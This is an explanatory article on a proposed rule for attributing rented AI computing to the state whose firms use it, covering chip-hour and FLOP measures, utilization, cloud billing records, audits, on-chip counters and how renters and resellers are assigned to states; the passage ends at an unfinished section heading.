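# Counting rented AI computing by the state that uses it

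## What it means to count rented computing by its user

Counting rented computing by its user is a proposed rule for dividing the world's AI computing among states. Advanced AI systems run on specialised chips, and the firm that uses the chips often rents them from a company in another country, which may keep them in a third. Under the proposal, the hours of computing that the firm uses count toward its own state, regardless of where the chips are or who owns them. No treaty uses this rule yet. Researchers who compare countries' AI capacity mostly count chips by location or by the owner's nationality, and these two methods can give quite different results.

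### Chips, data centres and cloud rental

An AI chip is a processor that carries out many simple multiplications at once. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists its usual features as circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, very fast memory, and support for the short number formats common in AI work. Developers use these chips for training, which produces a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer users. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100e.

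A data centre houses the chips and supplies power, cooling and the network that joins them into a cluster. The largest known cluster in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Tennessee, had 200,000 AI chips. Pilz and colleagues put its hardware cost at $7 billion and its power needs at about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households use. Few firms can afford a cluster this large, and those that can need to keep it busy to recover the cost, so much of the world's AI hardware is for rent. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent it to customers that include some of the leading AI developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use in December 2025 at about 1.7 million H100e and Anthropic's at about 1.2 million. Both companies own very little of the hardware they use.

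Cloud companies sell three levels of service. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents raw machines, installs its own software and decides what the chips compute. With platform as a service (PaaS), the customer brings code and data to a platform that the provider manages. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer rents finished software, such as a chatbot on subscription, and never deals with the chips. A firm that rents a cluster to train a model normally uses IaaS or PaaS, where it is fairly clear who the user is. This is less clear with SaaS, because the software company and its customer both have some claim to be the user.

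### One cluster, three states

A US cloud company owns a hypothetical cluster of 10,000 H100e in Malaysia. A Chinese AI firm rents all of it from January through March to train a model, and its engineers work remotely from Shanghai. A Japanese firm then rents all of it through December.

Malaysia is the host state, where the chips are located. The United States is the owner state, the home of the company that owns them. China and then Japan are the renting states, home to the firms that rent and use the computing. Each role gives a rule for assigning the cluster to a state. The location rule counts it toward Malaysia, the ownership rule toward the United States, and the use rule toward China and Japan, each for the time its firm had the machines.

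The location and ownership rules normally apply to an installed stock, the number of chips in place on a given date, whether busy or idle. The use rule needs a flow, a quantity of computing over a period. A car-hire company's fleet is a stock, and the miles its customers drive in a year are a flow. In the example, the stock is 10,000 chips on both 1 January and 31 December, and neither count reflects the 90 days when a Chinese firm had the cluster. A simple measure of the flow is the chip-hour, one H100e made available to a customer for one hour. The Chinese firm had 10,000 chips for 24 hours a day over 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, and the Japanese firm had 66 million over the remaining 275 days.

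| Rule | State that the cluster counts toward | Entry for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Location rule | Malaysia | 10,000 H100e installed |
| Ownership rule | United States | 10,000 H100e installed |
| Use rule | China | 21.6 million chip-hours |
| Use rule | Japan | 66 million chip-hours |

Another method is to count chips by which user has them on a particular day. A count on 31 December would assign all 10,000 to Japan and none to China, and a state could schedule its firms' rentals around the date.

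Real rentals can involve more companies. The cluster table behind Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* includes a planned stage of the Abilene campus in Texas. Under the 2025 plans, Oracle would lease the cluster, Microsoft would lease it from Oracle, and OpenAI would rent it from Microsoft. The host, owner and renter are all American, so the location, ownership and use rules agree. If OpenAI were French, only the use rule would give a different answer.

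The choice of rule matters once there is a limit. Suppose an agreement capped the number of AI chips on each member's territory. A firm in a state at its cap could rent chips in another country and train the same model there without raising its own state's count. It would not need to negotiate, because public cloud customers pick the location of their machines from a list. US export controls have a similar gap. They bar sales of the most advanced chips to China, but Chinese firms can rent computing offshore. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins note in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that Washington was considering limits on cloud services to Chinese developers as early as 2023.

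Host states could fairly make the opposite complaint, that a location rule counts computing as theirs when their own firms never use it. The same cluster table lists a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with "US Companies" and the Emirati firm G42 as its users. Epoch AI's very rough conversion from power to chips gives 20 million H100e by 2030. That is about as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025, based on the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google's 5 million H100e made up roughly a quarter of the total. A location rule would attribute the entire campus to the United Arab Emirates, including whatever part American companies use.

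### What the existing counts measure

The most detailed public maps of rentable AI computing follow the location rule. For the first, Lehdonvirta and colleagues went through the websites and customer interfaces of six large American and Chinese cloud providers in October 2023. They listed every cloud region (a group of connected data centres in one area) and recorded which of five Nvidia chips a customer could rent there. They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these regions, 101 offered AI-relevant chips, including 27 in China and 22 in the United States. Only nine offered the H100, the most powerful chip in the census: eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

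The number of regions is a poor measure of the amount of computing, however. The census does not include the number of chips in each region, which providers treat as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts interviewed could or would give a figure. The experts generally thought that American regions held more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, so China's lead of 27 to 22 does not show that it has more computing. Lehdonvirta and colleagues also left out the providers' nationality, which they called an important gap because a cloud company must obey the laws of its home state as well as those of the host.

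The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has built on this method. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes a version covering nine providers, which together receive over 70% of the world's spending on public cloud. The OECD now collects the data automatically and at the finer level of the "availability zone", and it ranks each zone by the best chip on offer there. A zone with a few dozen H100s therefore gets the same rank as one with fifty thousand. The OECD acknowledges this limitation, and also that customers can use the computing from abroad. It still considers location worth tracking because nearby chips give users faster responses, data centres bring jobs and investment, and a government can regulate computing on its own territory.

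*AI Compute Sovereignty*, newer work from the Oxford group by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, compares countries by the chips on their territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip vendors. It finds that a country's position depends on which of these measures is used. The census behind it has 225 cloud regions, of which 132 in 33 countries have AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. American companies run 87 of those 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. American companies therefore have about two thirds of the AI-capable regions by ownership, whereas the United States had roughly a fifth by location in the 2023 census. The two censuses differ in date and in the providers they cover, but most of that gap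 presumably consists of regions that American companies run in other countries.

Pilz and colleagues assembled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers and found that the United States hosted about 75% of their combined performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and they caution in a footnote that a machine's location doesn't determine who owns it or who has access to it. Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* draws on customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

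According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. Epoch AI says its dataset "tracks ownership, not usage". When an AI developer rents from a cloud company, Epoch AI counts the computing as the cloud company's, so the Chinese figure leaves out everything that Chinese firms rent offshore.

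Comparing China's 10% by location with its 5% by ownership does not support any conclusion about foreign-owned chips in China. The ownership figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI elsewhere estimates at roughly a third of all the computing in China, and the two estimates are based on different records and periods. Neither figure includes offshore rental, so it cannot be calculated by subtracting one from the other.

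*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) most directly connects the location of data centres with the nationality of their operators. The team collected 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States and looked up who operates each one, counting a company as operator if it runs the facility or provides the cloud service. American companies operate 18% of the projects but 48% of their investment value, and 56% of the value among projects with reported AI uses. Operators from the host country account for 11% of the value. Investment is only a stand-in for computing power. The team also could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, so the true American share could well be higher. Even without those unidentified operators, the host state and the operator's state differ for about half of this investment.

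There is much less data on users. Epoch AI began publishing estimates of computing by user in September 2026, but they cover only five American AI developers and are broken down by company, not by state. They also show capacity only on particular dates. OpenAI used perhaps 10–15% of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the five developers' combined share at probably under half. The users of the rest are largely unknown. Epoch AI's table of clusters has a column for users, separate from those for country and owner, but for a number of the clusters the only entry is "Cloud".

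### The case for each rule

The argument for the location rule is that the host state physically controls the machines. It can send inspectors, demand records from the data centre, or cut the power. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call territorial jurisdiction the most enforceable kind, and the one that every state has. A host could, for example, require an audit of a model's data and code before training begins. Chips also stay in place for years, which makes a stock of them easier to verify than a year of rentals. The host also gains investment, and could use the computing for its own purposes if relations with the renter broke down, so there is some case for counting the computing against the host. But the rule counts none of it against the state that rents it.

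One advantage of counting by owner is that a few companies hold most of the chips. The owner of a cloud knows what it has installed, decides whom to rent to, and sends the bills. Its home state can also give it orders about machines abroad. Richardson and colleagues point to the nationality principle in international law, under which a state may claim jurisdiction over its own companies wherever they act. The US Cloud Act of 2018, for example, already lets American law enforcement seek data that US companies hold in other countries. Reports from five or ten companies could therefore cover most of the world's supply, but nearly all of it would be counted as American. In the Malaysian example, the Chinese firm's training run would raise the US total.

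A headquarters also gives a state less control than it may appear to. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, separate the activities of companies headquartered in a country from those on its territory, and conclude that neither connection by itself establishes government control. Host and owner states can issue conflicting orders to the same data centre. Ownership can also be hard to determine when developers, investors and technology companies hold a site jointly. Epoch AI decides such cases informally, which is reasonable for research, but a treaty would need a firm definition.

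The case for the use rule is that the user ends up with the results. If states limit AI computing because they worry about what each other's firms can build with it, the relevant quantity is the computing those firms used. In the example, the Chinese firm leaves with a trained model, a set of files it can copy to Shanghai on the day the rental ends, while Malaysia keeps some tax revenue and an idle cluster. A use rule stops firms from getting around a cap by renting abroad. It would also let a country build data centres for export without using up its own allowance, which may be what persuades prospective hosts to join an agreement at all.

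However, the renting state is in the worst position to check what was used. The machines are in one foreign country and the records may be held by a company from another, so China in the example would have to rely on American billing data and Malaysian inspections to learn what its own firm had used. The other parties would have to trust the same sources. The firm may also have rented through a subsidiary in another country. The hardware also remains in Malaysia after the customer leaves. A host that seized it, or stopped renting it out and gave it to domestic firms, would gain 10,000 H100e overnight, even though an account that recorded only past use would have shown it with none. A use rule therefore probably needs a register of installed chips as well, even if the register doesn't count them against any state.

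## Measuring use in chip-hours and operations

A use rule needs a unit that providers can record and that means the same in every country. The two candidates are chip-hours and operations, the arithmetic that the hardware did during the rental. AI chips rarely work near their top speed, so the two units can give quite different measures of the same rental. A count of operations is more informative but harder to check.

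### Speed, time and quantity

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a calculation, typically an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is the number of operations it can do in a second, written FLOP/s. Multiplying speed by time gives the number of operations done, so a chip that runs at one FLOP/s for an hour does 3,600 FLOP, or one FLOP-hour. Electricity is measured the same way, with kilowatts for the rate and kilowatt-hours for the quantity.

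The abbreviations for operations and operations per second are easy to confuse. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) uses "FLOPS" for operations per second, while *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses "FLOPs" for a count of operations. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which a later order revoked in January 2025, used both measures. It required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing Through the Cloud*. It also set a separate threshold for computing clusters of 10²⁰ operations per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). About 101,000 H100s running at full speed would reach that rate and perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

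Pedersen and colleagues at Nvidia report that the H100 has 132 processor blocks. The matrix circuits in each block can do 4,096 operations on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, and they run at up to 1.83 billion cycles a second. Multiplying these three figures gives 989 trillion FLOP/s, which agrees with Nvidia's published specification. Over the 3,600 seconds of one chip-hour, an H100 can therefore perform at most about 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic.

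### One customer's month

To get from this ceiling to the operations a customer actually used, an auditor needs a formula. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose the following:

Operations (FLOP) = peak speed (FLOP/s) × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

The Chinese firm that rents 10,000 H100e in Malaysia can serve as the example. January has 744 hours, so its contract reserves 7.44 million chip-hours. Suppose that repairs keep some machines out of service and cost 240,000 of these, which leaves 7.2 million provisioned. Suppose also that each chip runs the firm's jobs for 700 hours on average, at 40% of peak speed. The calculation then goes as follows:

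1. The peak speed of one chip is 989 trillion FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, it averages about 396 trillion.
2. The active time is 700 hours, or 2.52 million seconds, so one chip does about 10²¹ operations.
3. With 10,000 chips, the total for January is about 10²⁵ FLOP.

Reserved hours are those the contract sets aside, and provisioned hours are those the customer could actually use. Powered hours are usually close to provisioned hours because machines normally stay on between jobs. Active hours include only the time when a job was running, and the number of operations executed depends on how heavily the job used the chips. Whether reserved hours that the customer left idle should count against its state's allowance is a separate question, which matters most for long contracts.

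Utilization has the largest effect on the total. The table keeps everything else in the example fixed, including the 7.2 million chip-hours provisioned.

| Utilization | Operations executed in January | Chip-hours at peak speed that would give the same total |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.1 million |
| 50% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.5 million |
| 90% | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.3 million |

The highest total is three times the lowest, though the bill could be the same. The difference could also determine whether a rule applies. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). If the firm spent the whole month on a single training run, the run would fall below this threshold at 30% and above it at 50%.

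Real figures tend to fall near the bottom of the table or below it. Pedersen and colleagues describe 35–50% as the healthy range for training, but their review of a group of Nvidia's own large clusters found an average of about 20% over two weeks. A true 90% over a month is probably out of reach for an H100, and a provider that reports it is almost certainly measuring something else. In one test by Pedersen and colleagues, a chip that only multiplied large matrices averaged 1.35 billion cycles a second instead of 1.83 billion, to stay within its power and temperature limits. At that speed, it could have reached only 74% of peak even with its matrix circuits busy in every cycle.

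### Why utilization is hard to define

Utilization often means the share of capacity that has customers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) conclude from high utilization rates and persistent bottlenecks that existing AI data centres are "broadly at full capacity". This measure is useful for estimating revenue, but a fully rented data centre can be executing only a fifth of the operations it is capable of.

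Another meaning comes from the standard monitoring tool for Nvidia chips, whose "GPU utilization" is the share of time the chip was running any program. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* warns that a high reading may come from a program that is stalled or waiting for data. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of a research cluster, reports that a job using only one of the 108 processor blocks on an A100, the H100's predecessor, can still show 100% utilization. The researchers switched to a finer measure that accounts for how many blocks are active, though an active block may also be doing little arithmetic.

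Even measures of arithmetic can differ in what they divide by. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) notes that software reports two versions of one such measure, one for the processor blocks a program used and one for the whole chip. A program that used only 66 of an H100's 132 blocks, but kept those fully busy, would score 100% on the first version and 50% on the second.

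The formula above uses the operations done as a share of the chip's peak, but it is not obvious which operations to count. Developers generally calculate how many operations their model's design requires and divide by the number the chips could have done in that time, which gives model FLOP utilization (MFU). Pedersen and colleagues instead multiply the share of cycles in which the matrix circuits are busy by the clock speed, reading both from counters on the chip. Their measure includes all the matrix arithmetic the hardware performs, even any that the developer's calculation leaves out.

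The developer's formula and the counters can give substantially different results. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results and recompute them later. In one run on 256 chips, the developer's formula ignored this repeated work and gave 26%, while the counters gave 34%. After a correction, the formula gave 33%. The chips also do some arithmetic on zeros, because they process matrices in fixed-size blocks and pad the edges. This typically adds 2–3% for large, well-aligned matrices, but it can add over 50% for small ones. An agreement would have to state whether repeated and padded operations count. Including them seems sensible, since the hardware did perform them and an inspector would not have to judge which work was useful.

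Developers also make errors. A training job on 288 chips appeared to be among the most efficient in Nvidia's clusters, with a reported efficiency of 54%, but the counters showed 26%. The developers' formula used matrix sizes that were much too large for parts of the model, and correcting them lowered the reported figure to 18%. Across 608 training jobs, the average was 25% by either method, but the two results differed by more than ten percentage points for about one job in five. Such errors may partly cancel out in the total for a country with many renters, but they would not for a country whose use comes mostly from one or two firms.

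### Converting between chips and number formats

Using peak speed in the formula also raises difficulties. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and each chip in a GB200 system has a peak speed of 2,500 trillion. An hour on the V100 therefore counts as about 0.13 chip-hours, and an hour on the GB200 chip counts as about 2.5.

These ratios hold only for a given number format. AI developers often use shorter numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. An H100 does 1,978 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed. GB200 chips also have circuits for 4-bit numbers, which they can in theory process four times as fast as 16-bit ones. If each chip uses the fastest format it supports, the GB200 chip is worth about five H100s instead of 2.5. The gain is somewhat smaller in practice. In tests on large matrices, Pedersen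 and colleagues found the 4-bit format about 3.4 times as fast as the 16-bit one.

Many training runs mix formats, so their effective peak lies somewhere between. Pedersen and colleagues weight it by the operations done in each format:

Effective peak = total operations ÷ sum of (operations in each format ÷ peak speed in that format)

If half of an H100's operations are 16-bit and half are 8-bit, its effective peak is about 1,319 trillion FLOP/s. A simple average would give 1,484 trillion, which is too high because the 16-bit operations take two thirds of the time. In a run on 6,144 chips, the team at times switched from mixed formats to 16-bit alone. The chips did about as many operations per second as before, but utilization rose because the peak was lower. A utilization figure is therefore of little use without the number format.

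A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, has rules for both capacity and operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines the H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or as a score of 15,824 on a scale that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. The H100 scores the same with 16-bit numbers (989 × 16) as with 8-bit numbers (1,978 × 8), so a chip isn't credited with extra capacity merely because it runs faster on shorter numbers.

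For training runs, the draft counts either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the operations actually done in the format used, whichever is higher. An hour of 8-bit work at full speed comes to 7.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, double the 16-bit figure, although the hardware still counts as one H100e. Developers therefore can't lower their count by switching to shorter number formats, which is presumably the rule's purpose. The rules for counting hardware and operations serve different limits, and an account that converted chip-hours into operations at a single rate would contradict one of them.

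Peak speed also leaves out memory. To produce text, a model must repeatedly read its stored parameters, and the chip's arithmetic circuits often wait for them. A chip with half the H100's peak speed but equally fast memory could serve some models nearly as quickly, yet it would count as half an H100. Scher and colleagues consider memory less important overall than operations per second, but their draft includes a separate limit on memory capacity. It requires monitoring for any cluster with more than 16 H100e of speed or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. An account of use could record each chip's model number along with its H100e value, so that states could revise the conversion later without collecting the data again.

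### The records that providers hold

Cloud providers already keep most of the records needed to count chip-hours. Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six commercial ones. They found that every provider records which hardware a customer requested and how many hours the customer used it, because the bill depends on both. Providers bill on-demand use in increments ranging from a second to an hour, while reservations run for days or months. These records would be very hard or impossible for customers to alter.

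Allocation logs record which machines were assigned to each customer, so a bill can be matched to particular chips. Providers also monitor power use and network traffic across a cluster to keep it working properly. Some collect node-level metrics, which are readings from individual machines, such as how busy the chips and their memory are. Customers can distort these readings by changing how their programs run, though this usually slows the programs somewhat. Power use gives a rougher estimate of the operations done. A working chip draws far more power than an idle one, but the draw does not rise in proportion to the number of operations.

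Providers normally cannot see a customer's code and data, because they design their systems to prevent it. They may be able to infer from the pattern of activity that a customer is training a large model. Classifiers have reached 95% accuracy in sorting AI jobs by type of model, although mostly on jobs that the researchers ran themselves. But a provider does not normally know which model a customer is training, or for whom. Each provider also knows only about its own machines, so a firm that splits its work between three clouds appears in three separate sets of records.

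Most of this hidden information does not affect a state's total. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its data centre to serve existing models while using all of it to train a new one. The lie would let the developer evade a limit on training, but it would not change the number of chip-hours.

Billing records still need careful reading because they can list the same use in several units. In an example from Microsoft, 24 hours of use appear as 0.24 blocks of 100 hours for pricing, as 24 hours consumed, and as 6 "normalized hours" after an adjustment for machine size. An auditor who added up the wrong column would be off by a factor of four or a hundred. FOCUS's *FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification* (2026) is an open standard that gives cloud bills a common format. One column, described in FOCUS's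 *Capacity Reservation Status*, labels each charge for reserved capacity as "Used" or "Unused". "Used" means only that the customer drew on the reservation, so the chips may have done little work. Support for the standard is also uneven. The AI cloud company Nebius exports its data in an earlier version, and its *Usage data conformance with FOCUS* lists capacity reservations as unsupported.

### Compute provisioning audits

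Avellar and Grunewald propose turning these records into regular reports called compute provisioning audits. Their proposal concerns US export controls, which as of July 2026 still did not directly cover cloud access. No rule requires the audits yet, but they would become useful if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, limited how much computing foreign cloud companies could sell to certain customers as a condition of buying American chips.

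The cloud provider would compile allocation logs and billing or usage records under each customer's identifier, along with any utilization or power readings it had. It would then use the formula above to calculate the operations in each customer's jobs, add them up, and compare the result with the total hours billed. Twice a year it would send the totals and supporting records to BIS or to independent auditors accredited by BIS. Neither the accreditation system nor the online platform for the reports exists yet. Avellar and Grunewald rely on private firms because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology.

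They rate the method as "novel" because no existing verification system uses it. They give it medium effectiveness, meaning that it offers real assurance but a sophisticated actor could get around it. They also rate it "relatively invasive", their middle grade for the access required. These ratings are the authors' judgements, not test results. A customer could evade an audit by spreading work over several providers, so the authors suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. The audit also depends on separate identity checks to establish who is behind each customer number.

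A provider that cannot measure utilization may assume a default value and apply it to the hours billed. The resulting FLOP total contains no more information than the hours did, since the provider has only multiplied them by a constant. With a 40% default, a customer that ran its chips at 20% utilization would appear to have done twice as much computation as it had. Reports should therefore at least mark which totals are based on measured utilization and which on an assumed value.

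To limit the burden, Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing only customers above some number of chip-hours per quarter, in countries with a high risk of misuse. A use rule would need a broader version of this proposal, because a count by state would also have to include the smaller customers, perhaps through a single total for each renting state. The provider would still compile and check its own figures. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods involve some trust in the companies that supply the documents.

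### Operation counters on the chip

A counter built into the chip could reduce that reliance on the provider. AI chips already have performance counters, which engineers use to find faults and tune programs. Pedersen and colleagues used these counters to estimate utilization. After they corrected for padding, their estimates for simple matrix multiplications were almost always within two percentage points of the true utilization. The method works without changes to the customer's program, and a reading every 30 seconds is enough.

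In these tests, the equipment's owner wanted an accurate result. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that users can control and reset ordinary performance counters, so an agreement would need secure meters that they cannot alter. Such a meter should record memory traffic and communication with other chips as well as arithmetic. It would also need a way to prove that a reading came from a particular chip and that nobody had changed it in transit.

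Ansari compares three designs. The cheapest adapts the existing counters, but it is the weakest against a dishonest operator. The second spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, and each one deducts from an allowance as the chip works. Ten thousand of these circuits, with under 40,000 transistors each, would take up less than 1% of an H100. They provide many points of protection, but each is physically exposed. The third uses a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that passes in and out of the AI chip. This design is easier to protect, but it might slow the chip down, and nobody has published a figure for how much.

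Secure metering is still at an early stage. Ansari says it needs research and development, while billing records could be used now. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work started now, enough chips would be in use between about 2032 and 2034. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes chips that stop working after a fixed number of operations, also expects the technology to take several years.

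Researchers are also looking for methods that work on chips already in use. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) argues that vendors can no longer observe their chips after sale, and that current security features cannot fix this against a well-resourced opponent. It proposes inferring a chip's activity from its timing and memory behaviour. This could help show that a supposedly idle cluster was busy, which is easier than producing an exact count. Even a perfect counter would record operations by chip rather than by customer, so the provider's allocation log would still be needed to divide the total between the Chinese firm and the Japanese firm that rented the chips next.

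### Which measure for which purpose

Provisioned chip-hours are the best measure available today of a state's total use. Providers already record them, and the totals can be checked. The hours of all customers, plus the hours when chips were unrented or under repair, must equal the number of installed chips times the hours in the period. In the January example, 10,000 chips over 744 hours give 7.44 million chip-hours, so an inspector with a reliable list of the chips can tell if any hours are missing. Operations have no fixed total to check against, so a low count may result from inefficient programs, a faulty formula or a false report.

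Counting chip-hours sacrifices some accuracy. If one country's firms run their chips at 20% of peak and another's at 40%, the second does twice as much computing with the same number of chip-hours. But counting operations would create a worse incentive, because a firm could occupy a large cluster, leave it mostly idle and use up little of its state's allowance. It also seems fair to count all the time a firm holds the chips, since it kept them from other customers and could have run them harder.

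A limit on individual training runs does need to be set in operations, because it tries to restrict the computational work that goes into a model. Chip-hours can still serve as a first filter. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer's total use is an upper bound on any single job, so bills alone can rule out most customers. Only those near the limit would need measured utilization or a closer inspection. EU rules already accept estimates based on the hardware used or the model's design, as long as the developer documents its method.

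Neither total shows how much computing a firm had at one time. Heim and colleagues recommend recording speed as well, since a developer may train part of a model with one provider and continue with another, staying under the reporting threshold at each. A large number of chips used over a short period would be a warning sign even if the total was modest. The entry for the Chinese firm's January could therefore list 7.2 million chip-hours on H100s, at most 10,000 chips at once, and no more than 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. At a healthy utilization of 35–50%, the firm probably executed between 0.9 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

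## Deciding which state the renter belongs to

A provider's bills list chip-hours by customer account, while a use rule has to assign those hours to a state. This is easy for a French company that rents in its own name. But many renters are subsidiaries of foreign companies, and some rent chips only to sublet them. An agreement therefore has to specify which company counts as the user and what connects that company to a state.

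### One rental under different tests

Suppose a Chinese AI firm in Shanghai sets up a subsidiary in Singapore. The subsidiary rents 2,000 H100s in Japan for a year, or about 17.5 million chip-hours, from an American-owned cloud. Five people handle the contract from an office in Singapore, while the engineers who run the training jobs work in Shanghai. The location rule counts the chips toward Japan, and the ownership rule counts them toward the United States. The use rule counts them toward either Singapore or China, depending on the test for which state the renter belongs to.

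| Test | State | How the firm could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting party, at face value | Singapore | Have another company in the group sign |
| Billing address | Singapore | Enter another address |
| Place of incorporation | Singapore | Register a new company elsewhere |
| Subsidiary's own headquarters | Singapore | Move a small office |
| Ultimate parent's headquarters | China | Move the parent's management |
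| Majority ownership | China | Sell more than half of the subsidiary |
| Beneficial ownership | China, if a Chinese citizen controls the parent | Spread the shares more widely |
| Where the operators work | China | Move the engineers or disguise their connection |

The tests that assign the renter to Singapore are the easiest to apply, because the provider already has the contract and the address, and company registers are often public. They are also the easiest to evade, because if Singapore's allowance ran out, the parent company could register a subsidiary in Thailand and keep using the same engineers and chips.

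Majority ownership is harder to change, but selling just over half of a company can shift all of its computing to another state's count. The Shanghai firm could sell 51% of the subsidiary to an Emirati fund, keep its engineers on the job and take the finished model under a side agreement. All 17.5 million chip-hours would then count toward the United Arab Emirates.

The beneficial owner of a company is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, even if it is held through other companies. Banks look for this person to find out whose money they are handling. Beneficial ownership works less well for assigning a firm to a state, because a large listed company may have no single controlling shareholder, and a founder can take another citizenship without changing the business. Ownership records are probably more useful as evidence of which company is the parent than as a direct test of which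 state the firm belongs to.

Counting by the operators' location comes closest to the physical act of using the chips. But it would count computing used by an engineer in Shanghai as China's, even if the engineer works remotely for a Canadian company. Large teams also work from several countries, and a connection can appear to come from the wrong country.

The best default seems to be the state where the renter's ultimate parent has its headquarters. This assigns a whole corporate group to one state, however many subsidiaries it sets up, and moving the real management of a large firm is expensive. It also fits the purpose of the use rule, since the parent can normally order a subsidiary to hand over whatever it has trained. The operators' location could serve as a warning sign. If a supposedly Singaporean firm's jobs all came from Shanghai, the provider would have reason to ask who owned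 it.

### When the customer is a reseller

These tests all assume that the provider knows who uses the machines. With resale, it may know only the company that buys from it. Suppose an Indonesian reseller rents 5,000 H100s from the American cloud for a year, or 43.8 million chip-hours. It rents 2,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary and 2,500 to a French firm, and 500 stay idle. The American cloud's records list only the reseller, so attribution based on them can stop there. The reseller's records list both of its customers, but it may not know that the subsidiary has a parent in Shanghai, so attribution based on those records can stop at the subsidiary.

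| What the records establish | Indonesia | Singapore | China | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reseller | 43.8 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The reseller's customers, but not their parents | 4.4 million | 17.5 million | 0 | 21.9 million |
| The customers and their ultimate parents | 4.4 million | 0 | 17.5 million | 21.9 million |

A first-buyer rule would count all use toward the state of the company that rents from the owner of the chips, which always gives the top row. It would need only the owner's records and would count each chip-hour exactly once. It would also give Indonesia a reason to find out who its resellers' customers are, since foreign firms would be using up its allowance, unless Indonesia had more allowance than it needed. In that case, resellers would gather there, and Chinese use would be counted as Indonesian.

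A last-user rule follows the chain to the last firm that an auditor can identify as deciding what the chips run. Later users of the finished software don't count. With complete records, the rule gives the bottom row, which is what a use rule is supposed to measure. But it needs every company in the chain to cooperate, and a firm that wants its computing to count toward another state benefits if auditors can't identify it.

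An agreement could combine the two by provisionally counting the hours against the first buyer's state. The reseller could pass the hours on by naming its customer and supplying evidence of the customer's parent company, and each transfer would subtract as many hours from one state's total as it added to another's. Hours without a known user would stay with the last company in the chain that an auditor could identify. Resellers in states outside the agreement would need stricter treatment, because counting hours against a state without a limit has no effect. Members could, for example, forbid their cloud providers to rent to such resellers unless the resellers disclosed their customers.

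Intermediaries are already a practical concern. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote access to US chips. If it did, any count that treated Megaspeed as the user would have recorded Chinese use as Singaporean.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

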